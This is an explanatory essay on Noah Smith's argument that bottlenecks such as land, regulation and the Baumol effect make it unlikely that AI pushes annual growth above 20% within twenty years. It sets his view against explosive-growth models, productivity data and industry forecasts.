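# Noah Smith on AI and economic growth: bottlenecks versus explosive growth

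## What explosive growth means and why some expect it

Noah Smith holds a doctorate in economics, worked as a professor and now writes the newsletter Noahpinion. He says transformative AI is already "here", but he thinks the economy is unlikely to grow by more than 20% in even one of the next twenty years. Some leaders and researchers in the AI industry expect growth near or above that rate, and they can cite a body of growth theory in which such growth occurs.

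The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin interviewed Smith on their podcast, Justified Posteriors, in the episode *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*. When Benzell asked how probable transformative AI was, Smith put it at 100%. Fradkin then asked about a specific threshold, at least one year of growth above 20% within twenty years, and Smith called that "unlikely due to various bottlenecks". The dispute is therefore fairly narrow. Smith accepts that AI matters a great deal but doubts that it will raise measured output that much so soon.

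### Growth, productivity and the Baumol effect

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, as the economist Anton Korinek explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Real GDP strips out changes in prices, so it rises only when the economy produces more or better things. Real GDP divided by population is GDP per head, a rough measure of how rich a country is. Real GDP divided by hours worked is labour productivity. An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour, so where the workforce is barely growing, almost all growth has to come from productivity.

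Growth compounds, which makes the rates in this debate further apart than they look:

| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson's 2021 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that GDP per head in the technologically leading countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. China averaged 9.5% GDP growth between 1979 and 2018, but it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. In *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate on explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress.

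Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. That is about ten times the recent global rate, and most later writers have kept the 30% threshold. Some theorists instead use "explosive" for growth whose rate keeps rising, whatever its level.

The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is the tendency of slow-growing sectors to hold back an economy in which other sectors grow quickly. Suppose that digital services take 10% of all spending and their output grows by 40% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is roughly the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, or 5.8%. But digital services get cheaper as they become plentiful, and people still want houses and nurses. If the digital share of spending falls to 2%, total growth drops to about 2.8%, even though digital output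 is still growing by 40% a year.

How far the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. When a sector gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one.

### The feedback loop

Davidson begins with ten thousand years of economic history. By the estimates he relies on, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The ancient figures are very uncertain. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended in the developed countries around 1880, because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth in those countries has been roughly steady since.

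AI could restore the feedback loop between output and labour. If a machine can do whatever a worker does, a firm can buy labour with its profits, as it now buys lorries or power stations. More output would then pay for more AI workers, which would produce more output. Some of them would do research, and their ideas would make other workers and machines more productive.

Growth speeds up in this loop because of what economists call increasing returns. Doubling the world's factories and their staff would double output, since any number of factories can use the same designs at once. Improving the designs as well would more than double it. This extra gain is too small to make growth accelerate unless the number of workers rises with output, in which case each round of investment can bring a larger proportional gain than the last.

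An obvious objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, so ever more researchers are needed to keep technology improving at the same pace. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) quantify this effect in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They write output as Y = AKᵝ, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (now including AI workers) and β measures how strongly output responds to K. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. The ratio λ/φ measures how much technology eventually improves when research effort rises, and they use a value of about 0.32, based on US data. Doubling research effort then raises technology by only about a quarter, but growth still accelerates if β exceeds 0.68. If copying the whole economy doubles its output, β equals 1, and doubling both machines and research effort multiplies output by about 2.5.

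Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30% without new ideas if AI labour is cheap enough. Using one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, they calculate that the computing power to match one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, their model gives growth of 30% a year if society saves and invests about a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. This result depends heavily on the brain estimate. With an estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices, though those prices were halving about every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

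### How much has to be automated

The case for explosive growth depends most on the assumption that AI can replace human labour in nearly every task. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that even incomplete automation could cause a boom, but its size depends heavily on the share of tasks left to people. If AI does most tasks in unlimited quantity and people move into the remaining fraction f, output can rise by at most a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

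If σ is 0.5, which is within the range they consider plausible, output can rise at most 100-fold when a tenth of tasks still need people, 16-fold when a quarter do, and fourfold when half do. Over Smith's twenty years, a 100-fold rise averages 26% a year and a fourfold rise 7%. Under steady automation, though, growth is slow at first and very fast near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. A single year of growth above 20% is therefore easier to reach than a long run of them.

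Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that good enough AI would cause explosive growth, and judge none of them decisive. They note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold before land or energy ran out, even with no gains in efficiency. These figures don't measure how quickly owners and planning authorities would let anyone use the land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu also use the history of past accelerations to estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower this estimate substantially and call it "unlikely" that such a bottleneck prevents explosive growth.

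Erdil and Besiroglu's treatment of regulation has a similar gap. Governments could restrict large training runs, keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to cut off training data. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to be evaded because so much money and military power would be at stake. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, than nuclear energy, which regulation held back. They also note that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers defeated the ban. They again conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. The English case is good evidence that a country cannot keep a profitable technology to itself, but weaker evidence that domestic rules requiring a human doctor or teacher would fail, since such rules can last for decades without any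 global agreement.

None of these writers treats explosive growth as certain. Erdil and Besiroglu give it about even odds this century if AI can do nearly all economic tasks, and regard anything under 20% as unreasonably low. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu went up to 65%, while Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Davidson gave it more than one chance in three if AI could replace human workers, and more than 10% for this century overall. He also wrote in 2021 that economic trends suggested no explosive growth in the following twenty years. His study did much to define the case for explosive growth, but its view on timing was not far from Smith's.

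### Newer models

Since 2025, researchers have tried to find out how much automation would be enough for explosive growth. Epoch AI, a research group, built GATE, a model that links investment in chips and algorithms to the share of tasks that AI can do. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, while 30% growth requires automating 50% to 70%. They had expected the Baumol effect to limit growth more. When they added several constraints, including workers who cannot move to other tasks and investors unsure how far automation will go, growth still reached 12% with 40% of tasks automated.

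Potlogea and Ho themselves give most of the reasons to treat these results with caution. In the standard version of GATE, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The model leaves out the time businesses need to learn to use the technology, and it doesn't separately account for the robots that manual work would need. But it also omits general technological progress, which would make growth faster.

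Other models focus on AI that does AI research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth accelerates if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a "singularity", the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

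*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits that condition into two. Each time research effort doubles, the supply of automated research labour must more than double, and so must the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. That limit has the same formula as Erdil and Besiroglu's limit on output. If AI becomes cheaper to run without learning to do the remaining tasks, people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

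Some models with very capable AI predict faster growth but no explosion. In simulations for 2025 to 2045, the research institute RAND found that an economy that adopted autonomous AI agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that used AI only as a tool. That would be an enormous gain by historical standards, but well short of ten times normal growth.

### Current forecasts from the AI industry

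In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) collect several forecasts that they doubt. They report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Amodei's January 2026 essay gave a sustained rate of 10% to 20%, according to the commentary *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. Neither account gives a starting date.

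Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". They also cite the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean that the economy would double every year, which is 100% growth. But the quote doesn't include a time interval, and two doublings in the decade would need only about 15% growth a year. Neither of the ranges reported for Amodei goes above 20%, so they are compatible with Smith's claim about 20%, unlike Aschenbrenner's forecast.

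In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy from 2026 to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it. They do not present the scenarios as predictions or assign them probabilities.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, against no AI | Annual growth by 2030 | Workers' share of income |
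|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Less than half a point above normal | 59% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | About twice normal | 56% |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 15% | 45% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, and even that is below the 20% in Fradkin's question. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, adds that this would probably require AI that improves itself. (It says an economy growing 15% a year would double in 4.5 years; with annual compounding, it would take about 5.) In Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults, typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, and about one respondent in ten held views that fitted the extreme one.

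The model may well be too cautious about research. In every scenario, AI adds little to growth through new ideas because physical tasks hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say their figures for this contribution are likely a lower bound. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Some of the economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

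## Smith's argument from bottlenecks

Smith doubts that growth will reach 20%, because AI mainly multiplies digital goods, while most of what people buy also needs land, buildings, energy or closely regulated services. He sketched this argument, without a formal model, in a few minutes of conversation on *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction* in early 2026.

When Fradkin asked which bottlenecks were the biggest, Smith began with land use and the regulation of physical things. AI can change the physical world only if somebody builds equipment for it, and builders need sites, permits, electricity and parts. In Smith's housing example, AI might invent swarms of small robots that cut the cost of construction, but regulators might not allow them. Governments could also keep AI out of much of health care and education, "even if it would be better".

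The rest of Smith's argument is the Baumol effect. He pointed out that GDP depends on relative prices. If AI made films, apps and advice almost unlimited, their prices would fall sharply relative to housing and nursing. Smith therefore expects digital goods to remain a "relatively modest portion" of consumption, however many are produced. He added that manufacturing is not a very large sector either, which limits how much automated factories could raise GDP.

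### A worked example

Smith gave no figures, so the following illustration is not his. Suppose that digital goods take 10% of all spending and that AI makes the digital sector 100 times as productive, while every other sector stays as it was. Suppose also that prices follow costs and that workers can move freely between sectors. Real income then changes by a factor of

(0.1 × A^(s − 1) + 0.9)^(1/(s − 1)),

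where A is the productivity multiple, here 100, and s is the elasticity of substitution between digital goods and everything else.

| Elasticity (s) | Rise in real income | Digital share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.1% |
| Approaching 1 | 58% | 10% |
| 2 | About elevenfold | 92% |

If the hundredfold improvement takes twenty years, digital productivity grows by 26% a year. With s at 0.5, the resulting growth in real income is highest in the first year, at about 2.2%, and then falls because the digital share of spending keeps shrinking. With s at 2, the digital share keeps rising, and total growth exceeds 20% in each of the last five years. The technology is the same in both cases, but Smith's forecast holds only in the first. As long as AI's gains stay inside the digital sector, whether he is right depends on how easily digital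 goods can substitute for other goods.

Better technology makes surprisingly little difference when s is low. At 0.5, even infinite digital productivity would raise real income by only 23%.

Dominic Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, objects to drawing large conclusions from such results because low measured growth can coexist with great abundance. If computer code becomes almost free, its share of spending collapses and further improvements barely raise GDP, but people still have all the code they want. He compares this to artificial light, which became enormously cheaper with little visible effect on GDP.

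This doesn't contradict Smith, who already regards AI as transformative and was answering a question about GDP. The hidden abundance may also be smaller than Coey suggests. The formula above includes buyers' entire gain from cheaper digital goods, which is still only 21% when s is 0.5. The true benefit would be far larger only if statisticians missed new products and better quality, or if people's tastes shifted as they grew richer. Coey acknowledges both conditions in a footnote.

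### The hosts' objections

Benzell asked whether high-quality digital products might eventually make up 99% of consumption. Smith answered "maybe" and said that their prices are very hard to measure. In the worked example, this happens only if the elasticity is above one.

The history of computing suggests the opposite. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that computers accounted for about 3.7% of US business income in the mid-1990s and 4.3% at the height of the dot-com boom, but only 3.0% in recent years. Businesses use vastly more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown, as would be expected with an elasticity below one.

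But the elasticity can change. Baumol's original example of a service that could not become more productive was a live string quartet, and as Coey points out, recordings have since become a good substitute for many listeners. AI could become a good substitute for some kinds of teaching or therapy. Housing looks much harder to replace, and Coey calls it a stretch to imagine code doing so.

Fradkin objected that high enough returns would defeat regulation. He said Elon Musk or someone like him could buy a huge tract of land in Africa and fill it with autonomous factories, and Benzell added that some dictator would accept $10 billion to permit it. Smith thought this was "probably right", but replied that the owner would still have to secure electricity and truck in parts, so production would respond slowly, and that a factory in Africa would not build him a house. This is a good answer for housing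 and personal care, which people consume where they live, but a weaker one for goods that can be shipped.

Smith also conceded that, once automation was complete, AI could build factories in the Arctic or on the moon. Most growth models predict explosive growth under full automation. His argument is therefore about how long the bottlenecks last, and he doesn't claim they are permanent.

Benzell then suggested that AI might invent extraordinarily good medical treatments, which would affect a sizeable share of the economy. Smith agreed that it could. Medicine is a difficult case for his argument because a new drug can reach patients through the existing system, even if the law never allows an AI doctor. Smith asked whether such sectors would grow fast enough to produce 20% annual growth, and said, "I don't know." He had no good idea what the hard numbers should be and was not sure that anybody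 did.

### Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links

Jones and Tonetti, who call bottlenecks "weak links", supply some of those numbers. In their model, production requires many tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so the tasks left to people limit output, as they do in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation.

Firms automate a task once machines can do it as cheaply as people, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that from 1950 to 2023, machines in US business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor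 productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Improving machines only at the tasks they already did would have helped little.

In the model, even extreme progress in a few areas produces only small gains. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, largely because studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour almost always find elasticities below one. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by just under a fifth. These gains are lower than the worked example would give, partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so no workers move from software into nursing. The gains also depend heavily on σ. Automating cognitive work would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if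 σ is 0.75.

The full model adds research, which machines can also take over, and so includes the feedback loop behind explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti run it in two versions. In the first, firms continue to automate roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year, as they have historically. Growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

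The historical version supports Smith's forecast, but the computer version comes close to contradicting it, because growth must pass 20% between 2040 and 2060, and Smith's twenty years end in 2046. In a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) presented a newer run of the computer version in which growth reaches 13%, apparently by 2040. But the computer version starts from growth of more than 4% a year, so the economy would already have to be growing at about twice the long-run American rate.

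### How far to trust the model

The weakest input is the estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and then judge how far firms had automated each task in each decade. This method puts the automated share of tasks in US business at a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They rightly call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half their estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

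The long-run results are also sensitive to σ. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (annual improvement of people at their tasks + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth rate.

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40, which meant infinite income after 178 years. Their March draft uses a σ of 0.3 and gets a Φ of 0.95 for the historical version, so growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. Their forecast for the next few decades changed less. Their January draft put output in 2060 at 19% above trend, and the March draft put it at 13%. Growth over Smith's twenty years therefore depends largely on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

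Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model is badly suited to answering this. Responding to the January draft, he complained that there was nothing particularly "AI" about it. In the model, new ideas improve machines in the same general way across all tasks, but real firms would have strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. It also takes the productivity of research from past data, though AI may make research easier. Coey would add digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and would let AI help people with a task as well as replace them.

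Some of these changes would matter less than Coey implies. Firms have always had reason to direct research at their most expensive bottlenecks, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Research also can't remove legal bottlenecks. Digital workers wouldn't change much by themselves either, since the model already lets machines fully replace people in any task the machines can do. They would raise growth mainly by taking over tasks sooner, which the computer version in the March draft partly covers.

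Coey's point that AI can help people work better is more damaging. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI let a nurse or an electrician do twice as much work, it would strengthen the weak link without automating it. Their model also leaves out self-improving AI, which is a serious omission. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their model with that of Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks. Coey offers no growth forecast of his own, and he admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

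Jones and Tonetti mention tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because the blogger expects general-purpose robots to arrive around then. Bayesian Investor expects the remaining bottlenecks to be mostly things like energy, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

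The disagreement here is mainly about robots. A model calibrated to the past can't establish when they will arrive, and if Bayesian Investor is right about the date, the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's forecast is wrong. Part of Smith's argument would still hold, because a robot that can run a kindergarten class would still need permission to do so, and land would still be scarce. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article on AI notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that political and organisational change can also be a limiting factor.

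### What market prices imply

The podcast hosts also asked Smith about an argument by the economist Basil Halperin and co-authors, who use interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. If people expected transformative AI within five or ten years, they would expect to be much richer soon, so they would save less and borrow more now, which would immediately raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). Real rates would also rise if people expected AI to destroy the world, since there would be little point in saving. Real rates have not soared, so investors as a group do not seem to expect either outcome soon.

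In a standard textbook formula, the real interest rate is ρ + γg, where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 20% raises the real rate from 3% to 21%.

Smith agreed that much faster productivity growth should raise the safe interest rate, because bonds would have to compete with shares that were almost certain to go up. He was less sure about the catastrophe case and asked who would be trying to attract long-term capital if the world were about to end. Benzell replied that a project could pay off in three years even if the world ended in four.

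Smith objected mainly to the method. "All propositions about real interest rates are wrong," he said, because so many poorly understood causes affect the rates at once. He agreed that investors have reached no consensus on transformative AI, which according to Fradkin is also Halperin's conclusion. But he doesn't treat low real rates as a puzzle or base his forecast on them.

He put more trust in share prices. The valuations of Nvidia and other AI companies were "pretty high", which he took as a sign that investors expected fairly robust growth. He thought these shares would have risen further if investors expected 20% growth and believed that chip makers, cloud providers and perhaps AI developers would keep much of the gain.

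Who keeps the gain matters because competition could pass most of it to customers, and very fast growth would then do little for AI companies' profits. Share prices also depend on the interest rates that Smith distrusts, because investors discount future profits at those rates. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the interest rate and g is now the growth rate of profits. If profits grow in line with the economy and γ is 1, faster growth raises r and g equally and leaves the ratio of price to profit unchanged. If γ is above 1, the ratio falls. Only companies whose profits outgrow the economy would clearly be worth more relative to their current profits.

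Share prices are therefore weak evidence of the growth rate investors expect, and even weaker evidence of the growth that will occur. Smith doubted that people know how to price a "god machine". If he is right, investors could fail to anticipate explosive growth.

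## Smith on slow adoption and the productivity statistics

Smith also expects a delay between AI becoming available and it raising productivity much across the economy, because firms first have to reorganise their work around it. This delay, called a diffusion lag, only postpones the gain from AI, whereas the bottlenecks in his main argument, scarce land and regulated services, can cap the total gain however long people wait.

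Delay alone can still determine whether fast growth arrives within the next twenty years. If every firm adopted AI on the same day ten years from now, growth would be just as fast as if they all adopted it today, only later. But firms adopt at different times, so the gain is also spread over a longer period. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It gives the largest extra growth in any single year if adoption follows an S-shaped curve and each additional tenth of the economy that adopts AI raises output by the same percentage.

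| Eventual gain in output | 10 years for adoption to go from 10% to 90% | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Tenfold | 29% | 8.8% | 5.2% |
| Hundredfold | 66% | 18% | 11% |

If adoption takes thirty years, even a tenfold gain adds only about 9% in the best year. Someone who expects AI to make the economy ten times richer can therefore agree with Smith about the next two decades. The table leaves out improvements in AI during those years, which would increase the eventual gain.

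### Electricity and computers

Electricity is the standard example of a long lag. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first put an electric motor in the engine's place and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant rebuilding the factory, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked.

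The switch from steam to electricity took about fifty years. According to AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely*, electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and completed the transition by the 1940s. The economist Brad DeLong draws the same lesson for AI in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, arguing that the hard part is reorganising work around the new machine, not installing it.

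Computers had a shorter lag. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age "everywhere except in the productivity statistics". In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the economist Paul Krugman that he had named this the productivity paradox. The gains eventually arrived. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, reports in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group that US labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s.

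The productivity boom from computers arrived late and lasted only about a decade. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares such temporary gains to those from the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. Growth stays higher for longer if a technology keeps prompting further inventions, as the dynamo did, or makes research more productive, as the microscope did. The case for explosive growth depends on AI having at least one of these longer-lasting effects.

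### Adoption at work

In *Roundup #80* (April 2026), Smith wrote that by most measures people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. But he also collected evidence that its use at work had stalled. A survey of American workers by Hartley and colleagues showed that use had fallen over the previous year, after a rapid rise. The Economist estimated from a Census Bureau survey that the employment-weighted share of firms that had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks had slipped by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall among firms with more than 250 staff.

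Other measures had merely flattened. In a tracker by Alex Bick of the St Louis Fed and colleagues, 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6% did so a year later. Ramp, a financial technology firm, found that AI use among American firms rose to 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off.

The measures differ too much to form one trend, and using AI at all is much more common than relying on it. A few weeks earlier, in *Roundup #78*, Smith had quoted a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that around 70% of firms actively used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This fits David's history, in which factories that installed electric motors but kept their old shafts saw little gain in productivity.

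Smith doubted that the plateau would last. Most of the data came from before December 2025, when he thought reliable AI agents first appeared, and he expected companies to find more uses for agents than for chatbots. Companies had also been adding AI to their existing work instead of building new business models around it. Once entrepreneurs learned to build such models, Smith expected "an explosion of AI-enabled productivity", as with earlier general-purpose technologies. He gave no figure or date, and the phrase doesn't mean growth of 30% a year.

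In August, Syverson wrote that business adoption had sped up and had been rapid over the past couple of years. This fits Smith's expectation but barely tests it, because Syverson gives no adoption rate for 2026 and the rates in his own analysis come from a 2025 survey.

### Whether AI has raised productivity

American productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about why. Smith was wary of confident answers before this debate began. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy* (July 2025), Smith dismissed much of the alarm about AI as ideas people repeat by reflex.

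In early 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the productivity gains from AI had arrived. Official statisticians had lowered their estimate of job growth in 2025 by about 403,000, while output remained strong. He calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7% that year, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes this as a transition to the "harvest phase", in which firms that have reorganised around AI begin to benefit.

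In *Roundup #78*, Smith concluded, "We don't know." He quoted objections from the economist Martha Gimbel, who pointed out that Brynjolfsson had compared revised job figures with GDP figures still awaiting revision. Changes in trade policy had also distorted GDP. Averaged over several quarters, productivity growth was about 2.2%, which Gimbel called strong but not unusually so. Immigration policy could account for some of that growth. If the workers who left the labour force were less productive than average, output per hour would rise even though nobody had become better at their job.

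Some economists moved towards Brynjolfsson's view when the figures changed. In January, Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* found no convincing sign of AI in the national data. In March, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas wrote that they now showed signs of gains from AI, and that the economist Jason Furman agreed.

Smith agreed that productivity had accelerated, but mainly credited the building of data centres. In *Something feels weird about this economy*, published on 7 March, Smith (2026) put productivity growth at 2.5% to 3% since late 2023, compared with 1% to 2% in Donald Trump's first term. The economist Ernie Tedeschi had noted that the biggest swing was in manufacturing, whereas the improvement should have been largest in office work if AI were making office workers more productive. Tedeschi attributed the swing to data centres, which are full of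 very valuable computers, so building them adds a great deal to measured output. Smith judged that data centres and computing equipment were contributing about as much to GDP growth as they had during the dot-com boom.

Firms were also running their machines and buildings for more hours a day. The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. It rose moderately in 2023 and 2024, but Smith noted that this growth had faded by 2025. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, the measure grew just 0.07%, while labour productivity grew roughly 2.5%.

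The last two figures come from Philip Luck, who offers a different explanation in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, arguing that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since shed the surplus. In the late 1990s, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. This time, output growth has barely changed, but growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year.

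Luck's best evidence comes from comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. This is a strong argument against crediting AI with the early part of the acceleration. But Luck's industry productivity data end in 2024, so they offer little evidence about agents.

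The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Syverson estimates that productivity growth rose from 1.5% to about 2.2% a year starting in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and when investment in AI was still small. People were also changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusually high rate after the pandemic, which could have raised productivity by itself.

Syverson also compared sectors, using data up to 2025. Sectors that had adopted more AI tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the correlation was so weak that it could be due to chance. It more than doubles when retail is excluded, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI. Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is "thin statistical ice", and concludes that it is too early to know.

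The latest figures add little support for a large effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts productivity growth at 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is close to Syverson's trend since 2022, although AI agents were available for most of the year. Single quarters are a poor guide because the annualised rate varies so much. Newsroom America reported only 1.4% for the second quarter, then 3.6% for the third in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

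### Smith's reply to Krugman

Smith was more positive in October 2026, after Krugman wrote that AI did nothing for most Americans. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) recalled Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Smith wrote that the United States was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology by then, although he called it a temporary interruption of a longer stagnation.

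They also disagreed about jobs. Krugman had argued that construction is only about a third of a data centre's cost, and that total spending on business construction was flat. Smith replied that employment was the better measure. Construction jobs had increased since late 2022, both in number and as a share of the workforce, even though the government was deporting many construction workers. He also argued that Krugman had largely ignored the boom's fiscal, macroeconomic and consumer benefits.

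A few days later, Krugman (2026) argued in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* that spending on data centres was displacing other investment. A typical campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion but employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The same sum would, on average, support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. If Krugman is right about the displaced investment, some of the growth that data centres seem to add would have come from other projects anyway.

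Smith's case for present benefits is consistent with his earlier caution. Construction jobs are evidence of a building boom, and they would exist even if the finished data centres turned out to be of little use.

### What the statistics miss

Official figures may not capture all of AI's effect. Syverson describes the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it. Firms must retrain staff and redesign their work to use AI well. Statisticians count the hours this takes but rarely count the result as an investment.

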